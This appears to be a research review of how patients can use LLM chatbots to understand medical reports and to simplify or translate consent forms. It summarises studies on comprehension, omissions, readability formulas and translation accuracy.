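| Correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 16 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Confidence, out of 8 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Reading time | 5 min 24 s | 2 min 38 s |

Participants rated their understanding of the original summaries quite highly but answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Patients may therefore not realise they have misunderstood a note, and studies that only ask people how well they understood a text can be misleading.

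The gains were larger for people who reported little health knowledge or low confidence with health information, and for Black and Hispanic participants. After adjustment for other factors, Black participants scored 0.63 points lower than white participants on the original summaries and 0.22 points lower on the rewritten ones. The finding for Hispanic participants is much less certain because they made up only 2% of the sample, about 11 people.

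The study under-represented the people most likely to struggle with a medical document. The researchers recruited through an online patient portal and required participants to read English. 2 Minute Medicine reports that 1,039 people enrolled, so nearly half didn't finish, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. Participants also read about a stranger's illness, which is less distressing than reading about their own.

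The researchers chose the prompts that gave the best rewrites, whereas a patient may just paste in a note and ask what it means. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025), a summary of a talk about the study, the team preferred prompts that focused on meaning over those that only asked for simpler words. The prompts focused on meaning made GPT-4 more likely to define a concept and explain its implications. Patients can also ask a chatbot to do this. The summary also notes that a health professional can check a rewrite prepared in advance, but not an answer that a patient gets from a chatbot at home.

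Four questions can't show whether a rewrite left out other important information. *AI makes physicians’ notes more patient friendly* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2024) describes an early test at NYU Langone Health in which GPT-4 rewrote 50 discharge notes. Their understandability score rose from 13% to 81%, but physicians judged only 56% of the rewrites entirely complete.

Simplifying a document one section at a time may reduce omissions. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025) compared this approach with simplifying the whole text at once, using GPT-4o on 20 heart patients' summaries. Experts agreed that the rewrites were complete in 92% of ratings when GPT-4o received one section at a time, compared with 78% when it received the whole text. Accuracy did not improve, as experts agreed that the section-by-section rewrites were correct in 80% of ratings,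 compared with 85% for the whole-text rewrites.

### Imaging reports

Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies in which LLMs, mostly OpenAI's, simplified radiologists' reports on X-rays and scans. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified versions and 2.16 for the originals. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which can be far from how well they actually understood, as the discharge-summary trial showed.

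About 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error, such as a wrong, missing or invented statement. Two studies counted clinically significant errors, which could change the apparent diagnosis or its severity, and found them in 0.9% of reports. Clinicians rated the simplified reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy but 3.79 for having no potential for harm.

Simplified imaging reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies. These additions can be useful, but a patient can't check them against the report.

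None of the 38 studies looked at patients who used an LLM on their own reports. More recent work has come closer. *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of 200 people with cancer who were having routine follow-up scans. Half received standard reports, and half received versions simplified by Llama 3.3 70B. The patients rated their own comprehension. Radiologists checked the simplified reports first, so the study can't show how safe an unchecked explanation would be.

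A randomised trial that measured comprehension with a quiz found a much smaller benefit. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 803 people recruited online were shown either a brain scan report or an LLM's simplified version of it. The average quiz score was 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version. Most participants had a degree and did well even with the original report, which left little room for improvement. The difference might have been larger with a less educated group or a harder report.

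Simplifying the reports made no difference to anxiety in this trial. People who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, though this correlation doesn't show that understanding caused the anxiety. By contrast, a survey from the University of California, San Francisco found that simplified reports reduced anxiety, according to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*. Participants in both studies read reports that weren't their own. The effect probably depends on the finding, since plain language can make a harmless result less frightening but can also make a serious one easier to recognize.

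### Laboratory results

A laboratory report usually gives each result beside a reference range, which typically covers the middle 95% of healthy people. One healthy person in 20 falls outside the range on any given test. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one result outside its range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure is usually lower because many blood tests are related. A result just outside the range often means little, but a large change from the patient's previous results can matter even if the new result is within the range.

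LLMs can overstate how abnormal a test result is. In *LLMonFHIR* (2025), physicians rated an app that uses an LLM to answer questions about a patient's electronic records. Its explanations of recent laboratory values received a median accuracy score of 4 out of 5, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 5. The main problem was that the app sometimes failed to retrieve the right results. When it found them, its summaries were generally precise, but it described some values as excessively high when they were only slightly above the normal range.

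The correct range also depends on the laboratory. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) warns that LLMs can give inaccurate reference information, and that much of a laboratory report is specific to a method or instrument. A patient should therefore use the range printed on the report instead of one from the chatbot.

Units matter just as much. A fasting blood sugar of 5.5 mmol/L (about 99 mg/dL) is normal, but 5.5 mg/dL would be life-threateningly low. If a patient types "my glucose is 5.5" without a unit, the model has to infer it.

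A chatbot can also suggest questions to ask at the appointment. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) tested LLM-written questions about laboratory results. Patients generally found GPT-4o's questions easy to understand but differed on how useful they were.

### A genetic report, line by line

A genetic report describes a variant, which is a difference between the patient's DNA and a reference sequence. The example below concerns a well-known variant linked to Tay–Sachs disease, a rare and usually fatal illness that destroys nerve cells.

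| Line | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | HEXA | The gene that contains the variant |
| Variant | c.1274_1277dup | Four DNA letters, at positions 1274 to 1277 of the gene's coding sequence, appear twice |
| Type of change | p.Tyr427IlefsTer5 (frameshift) | The protein changes from its 427th building block onwards and ends early |
| Number of copies | Heterozygous | One of the person's two copies of the gene has the variant |
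| Classification | Pathogenic | The variant can cause disease |
| Inheritance | Autosomal recessive | Disease normally requires a harmful variant in both copies |

This result shows that the patient is probably a healthy carrier of Tay–Sachs disease, unless the test missed a harmful variant in the second copy of the gene. If the patient's partner is also a carrier, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. Someone who read only the gene and classification might conclude that the patient has Tay–Sachs, and an explanation that omitted the word "heterozygous" could make a result relevant to family planning look like a diagnosis of a fatal illness.

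### A frameshift variant read as a nonsense variant

One parent surveyed by Blease and colleagues wrote that AI had read a genetic report "that was a frameshift and deemed it a nonsense". Both terms describe ways a variant can disrupt the instructions for a protein.

A cell reads these instructions in groups of three DNA letters. Each group either specifies one building block of the protein, called an amino acid, or tells the cell to stop. A sentence of three-letter words works in a similar way:

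- **Original:** THE BIG DOG ATE THE CAT.
- **Frameshift:** THE BGD OGA TET HEC AT. Removing the "I" from "BIG" changes every group after it. Adding or removing any number of letters that isn't a multiple of three has this effect.
- **Nonsense:** THE BIG STOP. One group has become a stop signal, so the cell never reads the rest.

Frameshift and nonsense variants are easy to confuse because a frameshift usually creates a stop signal too. In the HEXA example, "Ter5" means that the stop ("Ter" for termination) is the fifth group in the shifted sequence. In both cases, the protein is often too short to work, or the cell destroys the instructions before making it. Geneticists call this destruction "nonsense-mediated decay" even when a frameshift causes it.

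The mistake would change little for many families, since both types of variant often have the same classification and inheritance, but it can matter a great deal for treatment. Some drugs, such as ataluren, are meant to help cells read past the stop signal that a nonsense variant creates. They wouldn't be expected to help with a typical frameshift, because the cell would still be reading the wrong groups of letters. A parent who relied on the chatbot could spend months pursuing a clinical trial that their child can't join.

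Few readers would notice this error, because most people have never heard either term and the rest of the explanation could be entirely correct, including the shortened protein and the name of the disease. Blease and colleagues say that the participants who found such errors had unusual technical expertise. The same parent also caught AI giving the wrong number of exons (the sections of a gene that remain in the final instructions) for the gene MED13L. Both examples come from one person, so they can't show how often chatbots make such mistakes.

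Patients can check this point without training. The letters "fs" in the protein line mean frameshift. A nonsense variant at the same position would be written as p.Tyr427Ter, with "Ter" directly after the number. Some laboratories use an asterisk or an X instead of "Ter".

### Variants of uncertain significance

Most laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. "Likely" usually means at least 90% certain. A variant is of uncertain significance when the evidence is too weak or contradictory to put it in any other class, so the chance that it causes disease could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

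A variant of uncertain significance is a genetic change that nobody has studied well enough to classify as harmful or harmless. Everyone has many rare variants, and most are harmless. The more genes a laboratory examines, the more likely it is to find one it can't classify. The result isn't a diagnosis, a mild form of a disease or a warning that one is developing. It also doesn't rule out a genetic disease, because the cause may lie elsewhere.

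A chatbot can mislead a patient about a genetic result without saying anything false. If the patient asks about the gene, the chatbot will probably describe the disease linked to it, and some of the symptoms may match. That match may add little evidence that the gene is the cause, since doctors often order the test because of those same symptoms. A family that takes the result as a diagnosis may stop looking for the real cause. Relatives may also seek tests for a variant that turns out to be harmless, or someone may consider surgery to prevent a disease they were never likely to get.

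Testing the parents can sometimes help show whether a variant is harmful. If a severe childhood disease requires only one altered copy of the gene, finding the variant in a healthy parent is evidence that it is harmless, while finding it in neither parent is evidence that it may be the cause. Laboratories can reclassify a variant when they learn of more people who have it, so patients should ask their clinic when to check again. A chatbot that accurately explains an old report may repeat an outdated classification.

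### Questions about rare genetic diseases

Patients may also have broader questions about a disease, such as how it progresses or whether their next child could have it. There is little research on how well chatbots answer these. Zhan and colleagues reviewed 12 studies on rare diseases, while an earlier review of patient education across medicine covered 201. All 12 rare-disease studies used ChatGPT, and most assessed its accuracy, which was roughly 70–100%. Only four measured readability, and two considered empathy.

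Clinicians and other experts did nearly all the scoring. They can recognise a correct answer that a worried parent wouldn't understand, so these accuracy figures don't show how much patients learned.

The largest of the 12 studies, by Tao and colleagues, used 1,467 questions and answers about rare genetic diseases. Its questions came from real patients, unlike those in most of the other studies. Experts scored GPT-4's answers for accuracy and completeness. Zhan and colleagues write that the answers were highly accurate but still needed checking because of errors. Tao and colleagues call their two-page paper a preliminary analysis.

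A Korean study, *Evaluating the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Support Genetic Counseling* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at the errors. In autumn 2024, the team asked four chatbots 102 questions in Korean about Huntington's disease, spinal muscular atrophy, Down syndrome and ROHHAD, an extremely rare syndrome that causes rapid weight gain and breathing problems. Two professors and two postgraduate students scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written them.

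ChatGPT averaged 4.24, Gemini 4.15, Claude 4.13 and Perplexity 3.35. The researchers had expected Perplexity to be more accurate because it searches the web and cites its sources, but it sometimes relied on poor ones, such as personal blogs that led it to describe ROHHAD as a genetic disorder. Far less information exists about ROHHAD than about Down syndrome. Scores still didn't differ significantly between the four diseases, but four are too few to show that rarity makes no difference.

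Fifteen answers averaged below 3. Nine contained incorrect information and six omitted something critical. In the most striking case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a carrier of a chromosome abnormality a 1% chance of having a child with Down syndrome in later pregnancies, when the true figure is close to 100%. The carrier's two copies of chromosome 21 are joined, so each egg contains both or neither. If an egg contains both, the father's copy brings the total to three, which causes Down syndrome. If it contains neither, the pregnancy almost never survives.

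A chance of about 1% is the usual estimate for parents who have had a child with the common form of Down syndrome, so the model may have applied that figure to an unusual case. The notation may also have contributed to the error. Jeon and colleagues give the carrier's chromosomes as 46,XX,i(21)(q10), but a healthy carrier would normally have 45. A count of 46 with this abnormality usually describes someone who has Down syndrome. Patients should copy the notation exactly, because a single digit can change the answer.

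### Comparing the explanation with the original

A useful first step is to ask the chatbot to quote the line of the report that each part of its explanation refers to, and then find that line in the original. If the line isn't there, the chatbot may have invented it or may be giving general background. Patients can also ask it to put background in a separate section. Alabed and colleagues found that patients want to see the original and simplified reports side by side, a layout that makes this comparison easier.

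The details most worth comparing between the explanation and the original are numbers, decimal points, units, dates, left and right, and words such as "no" and "unlikely". In a discharge summary, the patient should compare every medicine and dose. To look for omissions, the patient can read the original section by section and ask about anything the explanation didn't mention. Pasting the text is safer than uploading a photograph, because the chatbot may misread a character in the image.

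These comparisons can show whether the chatbot has copied a genetic classification correctly, but not whether the classification is still right or what it means for the family. Those are questions for a genetic counsellor, a health professional who specialises in explaining genetic tests and inherited risks. Jeon and colleagues cite a Korean survey of 185 rare disease patients and carers, in which 79.8% had not received genetic counselling. People who have not had counselling can ask the doctor who ordered the test to check with the laboratory whether it has changed the classification since issuing the report.

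## Putting a consent form into plain language

A chatbot can simplify a consent form much as it simplifies a test report. An omission from a consent form can do more harm, because the patient may agree to a treatment or study without knowing about a serious risk. Still, many people need a simpler form. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the average research consent form at a US 11th-grade reading level (age 16 or 17). It also cites an estimate that 54% of US adults have literacy skills below a sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12).

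### Who checks the rewrite

Both hospitals and patients can use an LLM to simplify a consent form. A hospital or trial team compares the simpler version with the original, corrects it and gives every patient the approved version. The largest health system in Rhode Island has used AI to simplify its consent forms, as Mirza describes in *Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent*. A patient at home can paste the form into a chatbot, get a simpler version in seconds and ask follow-up questions. But nobody checks that version, and the patient would find it hard to notice a missing risk.

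Dave (2026), in *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, argues that researchers should decide in advance whether they are testing a chatbot as a tool for hospitals preparing text or for patients using it alone. Expert review can protect patients only in the first case. Dave was responding to a study of German health information by Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues, who accepted the distinction in *Authors' Reply* (2026).

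### How readability formulas work

Researchers usually judge a rewritten form by its readability score. The most common one for English, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand a text:

Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

If a consent form averages 30 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 11.7 + 22.42 − 15.59 = 18.5, which is postgraduate level. With 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, the grade is 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 5.6, which suits a child of about 11. Shortening the average word by a tenth of a syllable lowers the grade by about 1.2, as much as cutting three words from every sentence.

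The formula measures nothing else. "Sepsis may cause shock" has a grade of 0.7, below the first year of school, but many adults don't know the medical meaning of "sepsis" or "shock". Changing "high risk" to "low risk" doesn't affect the grade, and neither does shuffling the words within a sentence. Deleting a long sentence about a dangerous complication usually improves the grade.

LLMs reliably improve readability scores, but often miss the requested reading level. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that LLMs struggled to reach the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends.

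### An easier form that people understood no better

Emanuel and colleagues tested whether a lower reading grade leads to better understanding. They shortened a real 21-page consent form from a trial of a stroke-prevention drug into a medium and a short version, with tables, timelines and simpler words. People wrote all three forms without AI, so the study did not test either use of an LLM. The researchers randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one of the forms and imagine they were considering the trial. Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

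| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Readers who identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Readers who felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The short form had the best readability score, but its readers didn't do significantly better overall than readers of the long form. Readers of the medium form did best. Its readability grade was almost the same as the short form's, so word and sentence length can't explain the difference. The medium form's extra explanation probably helped. Among readers of the short form, 14.5% wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of the long form's readers.

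The participants weren't deciding about their own treatment, and the test partly measured memory. As in the discharge-summary trial, though, how well readers thought they understood did not reliably predict their scores. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomised experiments on treatment apps for insomnia and nicotine dependence, in which participants rated their own understanding. LLM simplification raised these ratings, but the researchers left tests of actual knowledge to future work.

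### Surgical consent forms

Early research on surgical consent forms focused on readability. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 simplified forms from 15 US medical centres, lowering their median reading grade from 13.9 to 8.9. The study did not measure how much information the forms lost.

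*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses. The researchers gave GPT-4o the liver-surgery consent forms of seven South Korean hospitals and asked it to make them clear to a first-year middle-school student while keeping all essential information. The rewritten forms had about a quarter fewer words, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%. Both Korean readability measures improved.

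Liver surgeons then rated the original and rewritten forms without being told which were which. The average rating for the description of risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, and the rating fell for six of the seven forms. A simple before-and-after comparison gave a P value of 0.06, slightly too high to be statistically significant by the usual threshold. A model that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters gave 0.01. Ratings for benefits and alternatives did not change significantly.

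The surgeons didn't report any risk as plainly missing. In the form whose risk rating fell most, GPT-4o generally kept the list of complications but dropped details about them. For liver failure and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), it often left out how serious the problem could become and how doctors manage or prevent it. Some of this detail may matter more to surgeons than to patients, but a patient who reads "liver failure" without an explanation may not realise that it can be fatal.

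Oh and colleagues had hospital forms in mind, but any patient could have typed the prompt they used, and nobody corrected the output. So the study gives some idea of what a patient would get when working alone. It can't show what patients would understand, because none took part.

*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent texts written by doctors and by DeepSeek-V4-pro for 70 rheumatology patients in Beijing. The model drafted its texts from each patient's records, a task for a hospital team, and the researchers assessed the drafts uncorrected. Reviewers found omissions in 14 of the doctors' texts and six of the model's, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 19 of the model's texts contained unsupported statements about the patient, and none of the doctors' did. The model's texts were also harder to read. DeepSeek wrote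 new texts rather than simplifying existing forms, so its error rates may not apply to simplification.

### Forms for clinical trials

US rules require a research consent form to begin with a concise summary of the main reasons for and against taking part. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a trial team could use an LLM to write this summary. They gave the protocols (detailed plans) of four studies to an open model, Mistral 8x22B, and compared its summaries with those written by people. Eight of the researchers served as evaluators, two for each study.

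The model's summaries had an average reading grade of 7.95, compared with 8.38 for the human-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy and completeness were also similar. The model did much better on "understandability", scoring 90.6% compared with 67.2% for the human writers. Evaluators scored this using a checklist of items each summary should include, such as the study's purpose and a statement that participation was voluntary. They did not test whether patients understood the summaries. The researchers had also used the checklist to design the model's prompts, which gave it an advantage.

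One of the model's summaries left out the common discomforts of COVID-19 tests because the protocol didn't mention them. The human writer had included them. An accurate summary of a protocol can therefore omit information that patients need.

In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials* (2024), Gao, Varshney and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise consent forms and write quiz questions about them. Four clinicians first checked summaries of 11 forms. Inaccurate or invented statements tended to appear when the prompt asked about a topic that the form didn't cover. An oncologist then corrected five summaries of cancer trials before 13 patients saw them, so this part tested GPT-4's summaries combined with expert correction. Eleven of the 13 patients said the summary had improved their understanding of a trial they had just discussed with staff. This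 part had no comparison group and didn't test what the patients had learned.

In the larger quiz experiment, GPT-4 wrote 1,335 multiple-choice questions from 91 consent forms, and 504 online readers with varied backgrounds answered them while looking at the forms. The readers' most popular answer matched GPT-4's on 97.9% of the questions. The researchers examined 78 questions on which readers mostly disagreed with GPT-4 and with one another. The readers were mistaken on 27 of these. On 17 others, GPT-4's answer was wrong or more than one answer was right, and on another 18, the form didn't contain the information needed.

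A patient could use the same method by asking a chatbot for a quiz on the form and looking up each answer in the original. This tests understanding better than asking "Does that make sense?", though nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions. None of these studies followed patients who simplified their own forms at home and then decided whether to sign.

### How much a rewrite can leave out

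Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, tested something closer to what a patient might do alone, although they used summaries of medical research rather than consent forms. They asked six LLMs to rewrite 100 summaries at different reading levels and lengths. They counted how many of the original links between a disease and its causes, symptoms, treatments or complications remained. On average, the models kept about half. They lost 6 to 13 percentage points more when writing for middle-school readers than for postgraduates. Longer rewrites also left out many of the original facts.

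Results for a consent form may be better or worse. The count gave a technical detail about a disease's mechanism the same weight as a dangerous complication, though a good plain-language version may leave out the technical detail. Chen and Wang also used GPT-4 to extract and compare the facts, and people checked only samples. They tested model versions available between March and May 2025.

The wording of the prompt may affect the result. *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials*, a study of information about home oxygen for newborn babies, warns that a model told only to use simple language often makes text easier to read by deleting content. Koliou and colleagues suggest telling the model to use only the supplied text, keep every important risk, benefit and alternative, preserve all numbers and time periods, and point out missing information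 instead of inventing it. They describe this as an untested example. When Chen and Wang added instructions to correct common errors, most models omitted nearly as much as before. A careful prompt is worth using, but the patient still needs to check the result.

Another option is to leave the form as it is and ask for a glossary of its difficult terms. This is one of seven uses of LLMs in consent that Bierer, Baker and colleagues (2026) review in *Large Language Models in Informed Consent*. A glossary can contain mistakes, but the reader still has the original form with all the risks it lists.

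### A checklist that catches a missing risk

The first row below is an invented risk paragraph for a drug trial. The second is a rewrite that leaves out a rare but serious harm, and the third restores it.

| Version | Text | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Previous participants frequently experienced vomiting (one in five) and headaches (one in ten). Approximately three in a hundred developed temporary abnormalities in blood tests of liver function. Approximately one in two thousand developed acute liver failure, which necessitated transplantation or resulted in death. Participants who develop yellowing of the skin or dark urine should discontinue the medication immediately and contact the study doctor. | 15.3 |
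| Unsafe rewrite | The drug may make you vomit or give you a headache. It may also affect your liver. We will check this with blood tests. Most side effects are mild and go away. | 1.9 |
| Corrected rewrite | About one in five people vomited, and one in ten had headaches. About three in a hundred had abnormal liver tests for a short time. About one in two thousand had liver failure and needed a new liver or died. If your skin turns yellow or your urine turns dark, stop the drug and call the study doctor at once. | 6.0 |

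The unsafe version has by far the best readability score, and a patient who saw only that version would have no reason to suspect a problem. It mentions the liver, so even someone looking for liver risks might be satisfied. The corrected version is still easy to read.

To find such gaps, the patient should fill in a checklist from the original form and then look for each entry in the rewrite. Starting with the rewrite doesn't work, because nothing in it shows that a risk was left out.

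| Item | What to look for in the original |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why doctors recommend the treatment or are running the study |
| Procedure | What will happen, how often and for how long |
| Each risk with its frequency | Every harm, how often it occurs, how serious it is and what to do if it happens |
| Alternatives | Other options, including no treatment |
| Right to withdraw | How to refuse or stop, and what care is available afterwards |
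| Costs | What the patient or insurer must pay, including for treating an injury |
| Contact | Whom to call with questions or in an emergency |

In the example, the entry for risks lists four harms: vomiting (one in five), headaches (one in ten), temporary liver abnormalities (three in a hundred) and liver failure (one in two thousand). The unsafe rewrite contains none of these frequencies. A patient who checks it for "one in two thousand" will easily see that liver failure is missing, along with the instruction to stop the drug.

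These seven items overlap with the elements of US research consent forms on which Gao and colleagues based their quiz questions. The forms must describe foreseeable risks but aren't explicitly required to give their frequency. They must also cover the confidentiality of records, which research participants can add to the checklist.

A patient who finds the original form too difficult can ask the chatbot to fill in the checklist, quote the relevant sentence for each entry and write "not stated" where the form gives no answer. The chatbot may miss the same risk again, so the patient should at least go through the form's risk section and mark every harm and number. The checklist also can't reveal a risk that the form omits. If an entry is blank or a harm has no frequency, the patient needs to ask the clinical team.

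### Whether a summary can support valid consent

A patient who reads only a chatbot's summary and then signs the full form can arguably still give valid consent. Consent depends on understanding the information relevant to the decision, and reading every page is neither necessary nor enough for that. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, people who read three pages understood about as much as those who read 21. If the long form is good enough, it is hard to reject the short one for leaving its readers less informed. A patient who would otherwise have signed without reading anything may also learn more from a summary. The conversation with the clinician, which none of these written tests measured, can fill some of the gaps.

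The case against is that patients can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. Someone who read the unsafe rewrite might join the trial believing that any liver problem would be mild, and signing a form that mentions liver failure would not correct that belief. Emanuel and colleagues' short form is also a poor comparison for a private chatbot summary, because experts wrote it and a research ethics board reviewed it. Even so, its readers understood less than those who had the 14-page form. Giving patients both documents may not solve the problem, since Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence that people given a summary routinely ignore the full form.

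Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised UK study of imagined consultations in which 87.6% of participants judged AI-supported consent to be valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or surgeon, more than 93% were satisfied. The participants' opinions can't show whether a real patient had received and understood the necessary information.

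Valid consent depends on whether the patient had learned, from any source, everything that could reasonably have changed the decision. If the study doctor had clearly explained the risk of liver failure and the patient understood it, leaving it out of the summary would not invalidate the consent. If nobody had explained it, the consent would be seriously flawed, even if the patient had signed a complete form. The legal test varies between countries. Oh and colleagues warn that in South Korea, where doctors have a legal duty to explain a treatment, an oversimplified form could itself be inadequate.

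A summary can support valid consent, but an unchecked one is not enough by itself. A patient who has read only a summary should tell the clinician before signing, because the clinician can't correct a gap they don't know about.

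## Translating a consent form into another language

A plain English consent form is of little use to a patient who doesn't read English. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) counts 28.5 million people in the United States who speak, read or understand English less than very well. About half of the adults in this group report at least one language barrier in a healthcare setting. In Germany, language barriers affect about 10% of contacts with patients, according to MiGAZIN's *Sprachbarrieren im Gesundheitswesen gefährden die Patientensicherheit* (2026). Researchers there want professional interpreters to replace the children and cleaners who now step in.

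### Missing translations and clinical trials

Hospitals often have no translated form to offer. Velez, Glenn and colleagues (2023), in *Consent document translation expense hinders inclusive clinical trial enrolment*, examined 12,082 consent forms that patients at a Los Angeles cancer centre signed for studies between 2013 and 2018. Of the 758 studies, 34.4% had a translated form at some point, but only 18 had one when they opened. The median form was about 7,500 words and would cost an estimated $1,498 to translate into one language, and changes to the study plan would add to that cost.

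When a drug company sponsors a study, it usually pays for translation on top of the agreed budget. In other studies, the lead researcher generally has to find the money. Patients with limited English proficiency accounted for 5.5% of signatures in company-sponsored studies and 2.8% in the others. The whole difference came from patients who signed a form in their own language (3.7% versus 1.0%). The share who signed a form in another language, generally English, was 1.8% in both.

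This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that a lack of translated forms keeps patients out. The records cover only people who signed, so they don't show how many patients were never offered a study or declined one. The two kinds of study might also attract different patients, but evidence from 18 patients who signed forms for both counts against that explanation. Each signed one form in their own language and one in another language. For 16 of them, the form in the other language came from the study without a company sponsor.

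Some trials exclude these patients. *Analysis of eligibility criteria in Alzheimer’s and related dementias clinical trials* found a language restriction in the published criteria of 93 of 196 trials, 82 of which required proficiency in English. Another 42 had a language requirement in their grant applications but not in their published criteria. In *Narrative Review of Emergency Medicine Clinical Research Examining Exclusion by Language*, more than half of the studies excluded patients who preferred a language other than English. In Britain's East Midlands, *English language ability as an exclusion criterion in emergency research* found such criteria in only 23 of 129 studies.

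A translated consent form wouldn't open all of these trials to people who don't speak English. *Evaluating the frequency of English language requirements in clinical trial eligibility criteria* accepts that a trial may need English speakers if it measures results with questionnaires validated only in English. One research professional surveyed in the East Midlands complained that even multinational companies sometimes give this reason for refusing to provide other languages.

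### The London cancer-consent study

*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (2026) tested whether translation helps people understand a cancer treatment. The researchers recruited adults in London who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti, a related language whose speakers often read Bengali. Participants imagined supporting a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer. The treatment could prolong life and improve its quality but not cure the disease.

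The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of two Bengali translations of an easy-to-read booklet, one by a professional and the other by Google Translate. Independent assessors who did not know which was which then marked both translations against the criteria of a professional translation exam.

| | Professional | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 100 | 73 (pass) | 51 (fail) |
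| Critical errors, which changed the meaning completely or made the text unusable | 1 | 11 |
| Other accuracy problems | 4 | 19 |
| Readers who understood the aim of treatment | 9 of 60 (15.0%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |

One of the critical errors turned a line about the medicine killing as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction to the patient to kill them.

Few readers of either version understood the aim of treatment. Asked whether it was true or false that the medicines could cure myeloma completely, only 48.3% of those with the professional translation and 39.4% of those with the machine translation answered correctly, no better than guessing. The similar scores don't show that the errors were harmless, because a test has little chance of detecting a difference between two versions when hardly anyone understands either. The result also shows that an accurate translation of a simple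 booklet may not be enough to make the aim of treatment clear.

One to two weeks later, 91 participants took part in a simulated consent consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Half received the usual English form, and the others received a form with a professional Bengali translation printed line by line alongside the English. Of those with the bilingual form, 60.0% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8% of those with the English form (adjusted odds ratio 3.73, 95% confidence interval 1.38 to 10.14).

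The bilingual form may have helped because participants could read along and interpreters could read out the printed Bengali for specialist terms instead of improvising. Still, 40% of the people who had a professional translation, an interpreter and a doctor misunderstood the purpose of the treatment. The participants were healthy volunteers rather than patients.

### Accuracy in different languages

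A chatbot may translate better or worse than Google Translate, which is a dedicated translation program. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 20 sets of instructions from a US children's hospital. They compared its translations into six languages with professional translations and with ChatGPT translations that a professional had corrected. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers scored the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them.

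ChatGPT alone did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its average score for overall quality was 2.4, compared with 3.6 for professional translators. It did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Bengali, and generally somewhat worse in Arabic and Chinese.

For an LLM, the amount of digital text in a language can matter more than the number of speakers. Spanish has a great deal, while Somali, Armenian and Haitian Creole have relatively little. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the scores, because Chinese has far more than Bengali, yet ChatGPT did worse relative to professional translators in Chinese than in Bengali. Brewster and colleagues suggest that differences from English in grammar and sentence structure may also affect the results. Good results in one language are therefore weak evidence of how well an LLM will translate into another.

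Differences in software, texts and measures may explain why the good Bengali score seems to conflict with the London study. A translation can also get a good average rating and still contain a few dangerous sentences, which the London assessors counted separately.

The evidence is strongest for Spanish. In *An Evaluation of English to Spanish Medical Translation by Large Language Models* (Riina, Patlolla and colleagues, 2024), three interpreters scored 100 translated sentences for how well they preserved the meaning. GPT-4o averaged 4.79 out of 5 and Google Translate 4.72. Aguila, a smaller LLM built for Spanish and Catalan, averaged 3.64 and sometimes added false information or Catalan words. The English sentences came from a public website written for patients, so they were easier than most consent forms.

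In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of real hospital instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. LLMs can also help when neither language is English. Chao (2026) found ChatGPT more accurate than Google Translate for Chinese-to-Japanese medical consultations, but recommends using it only alongside professional interpreters.

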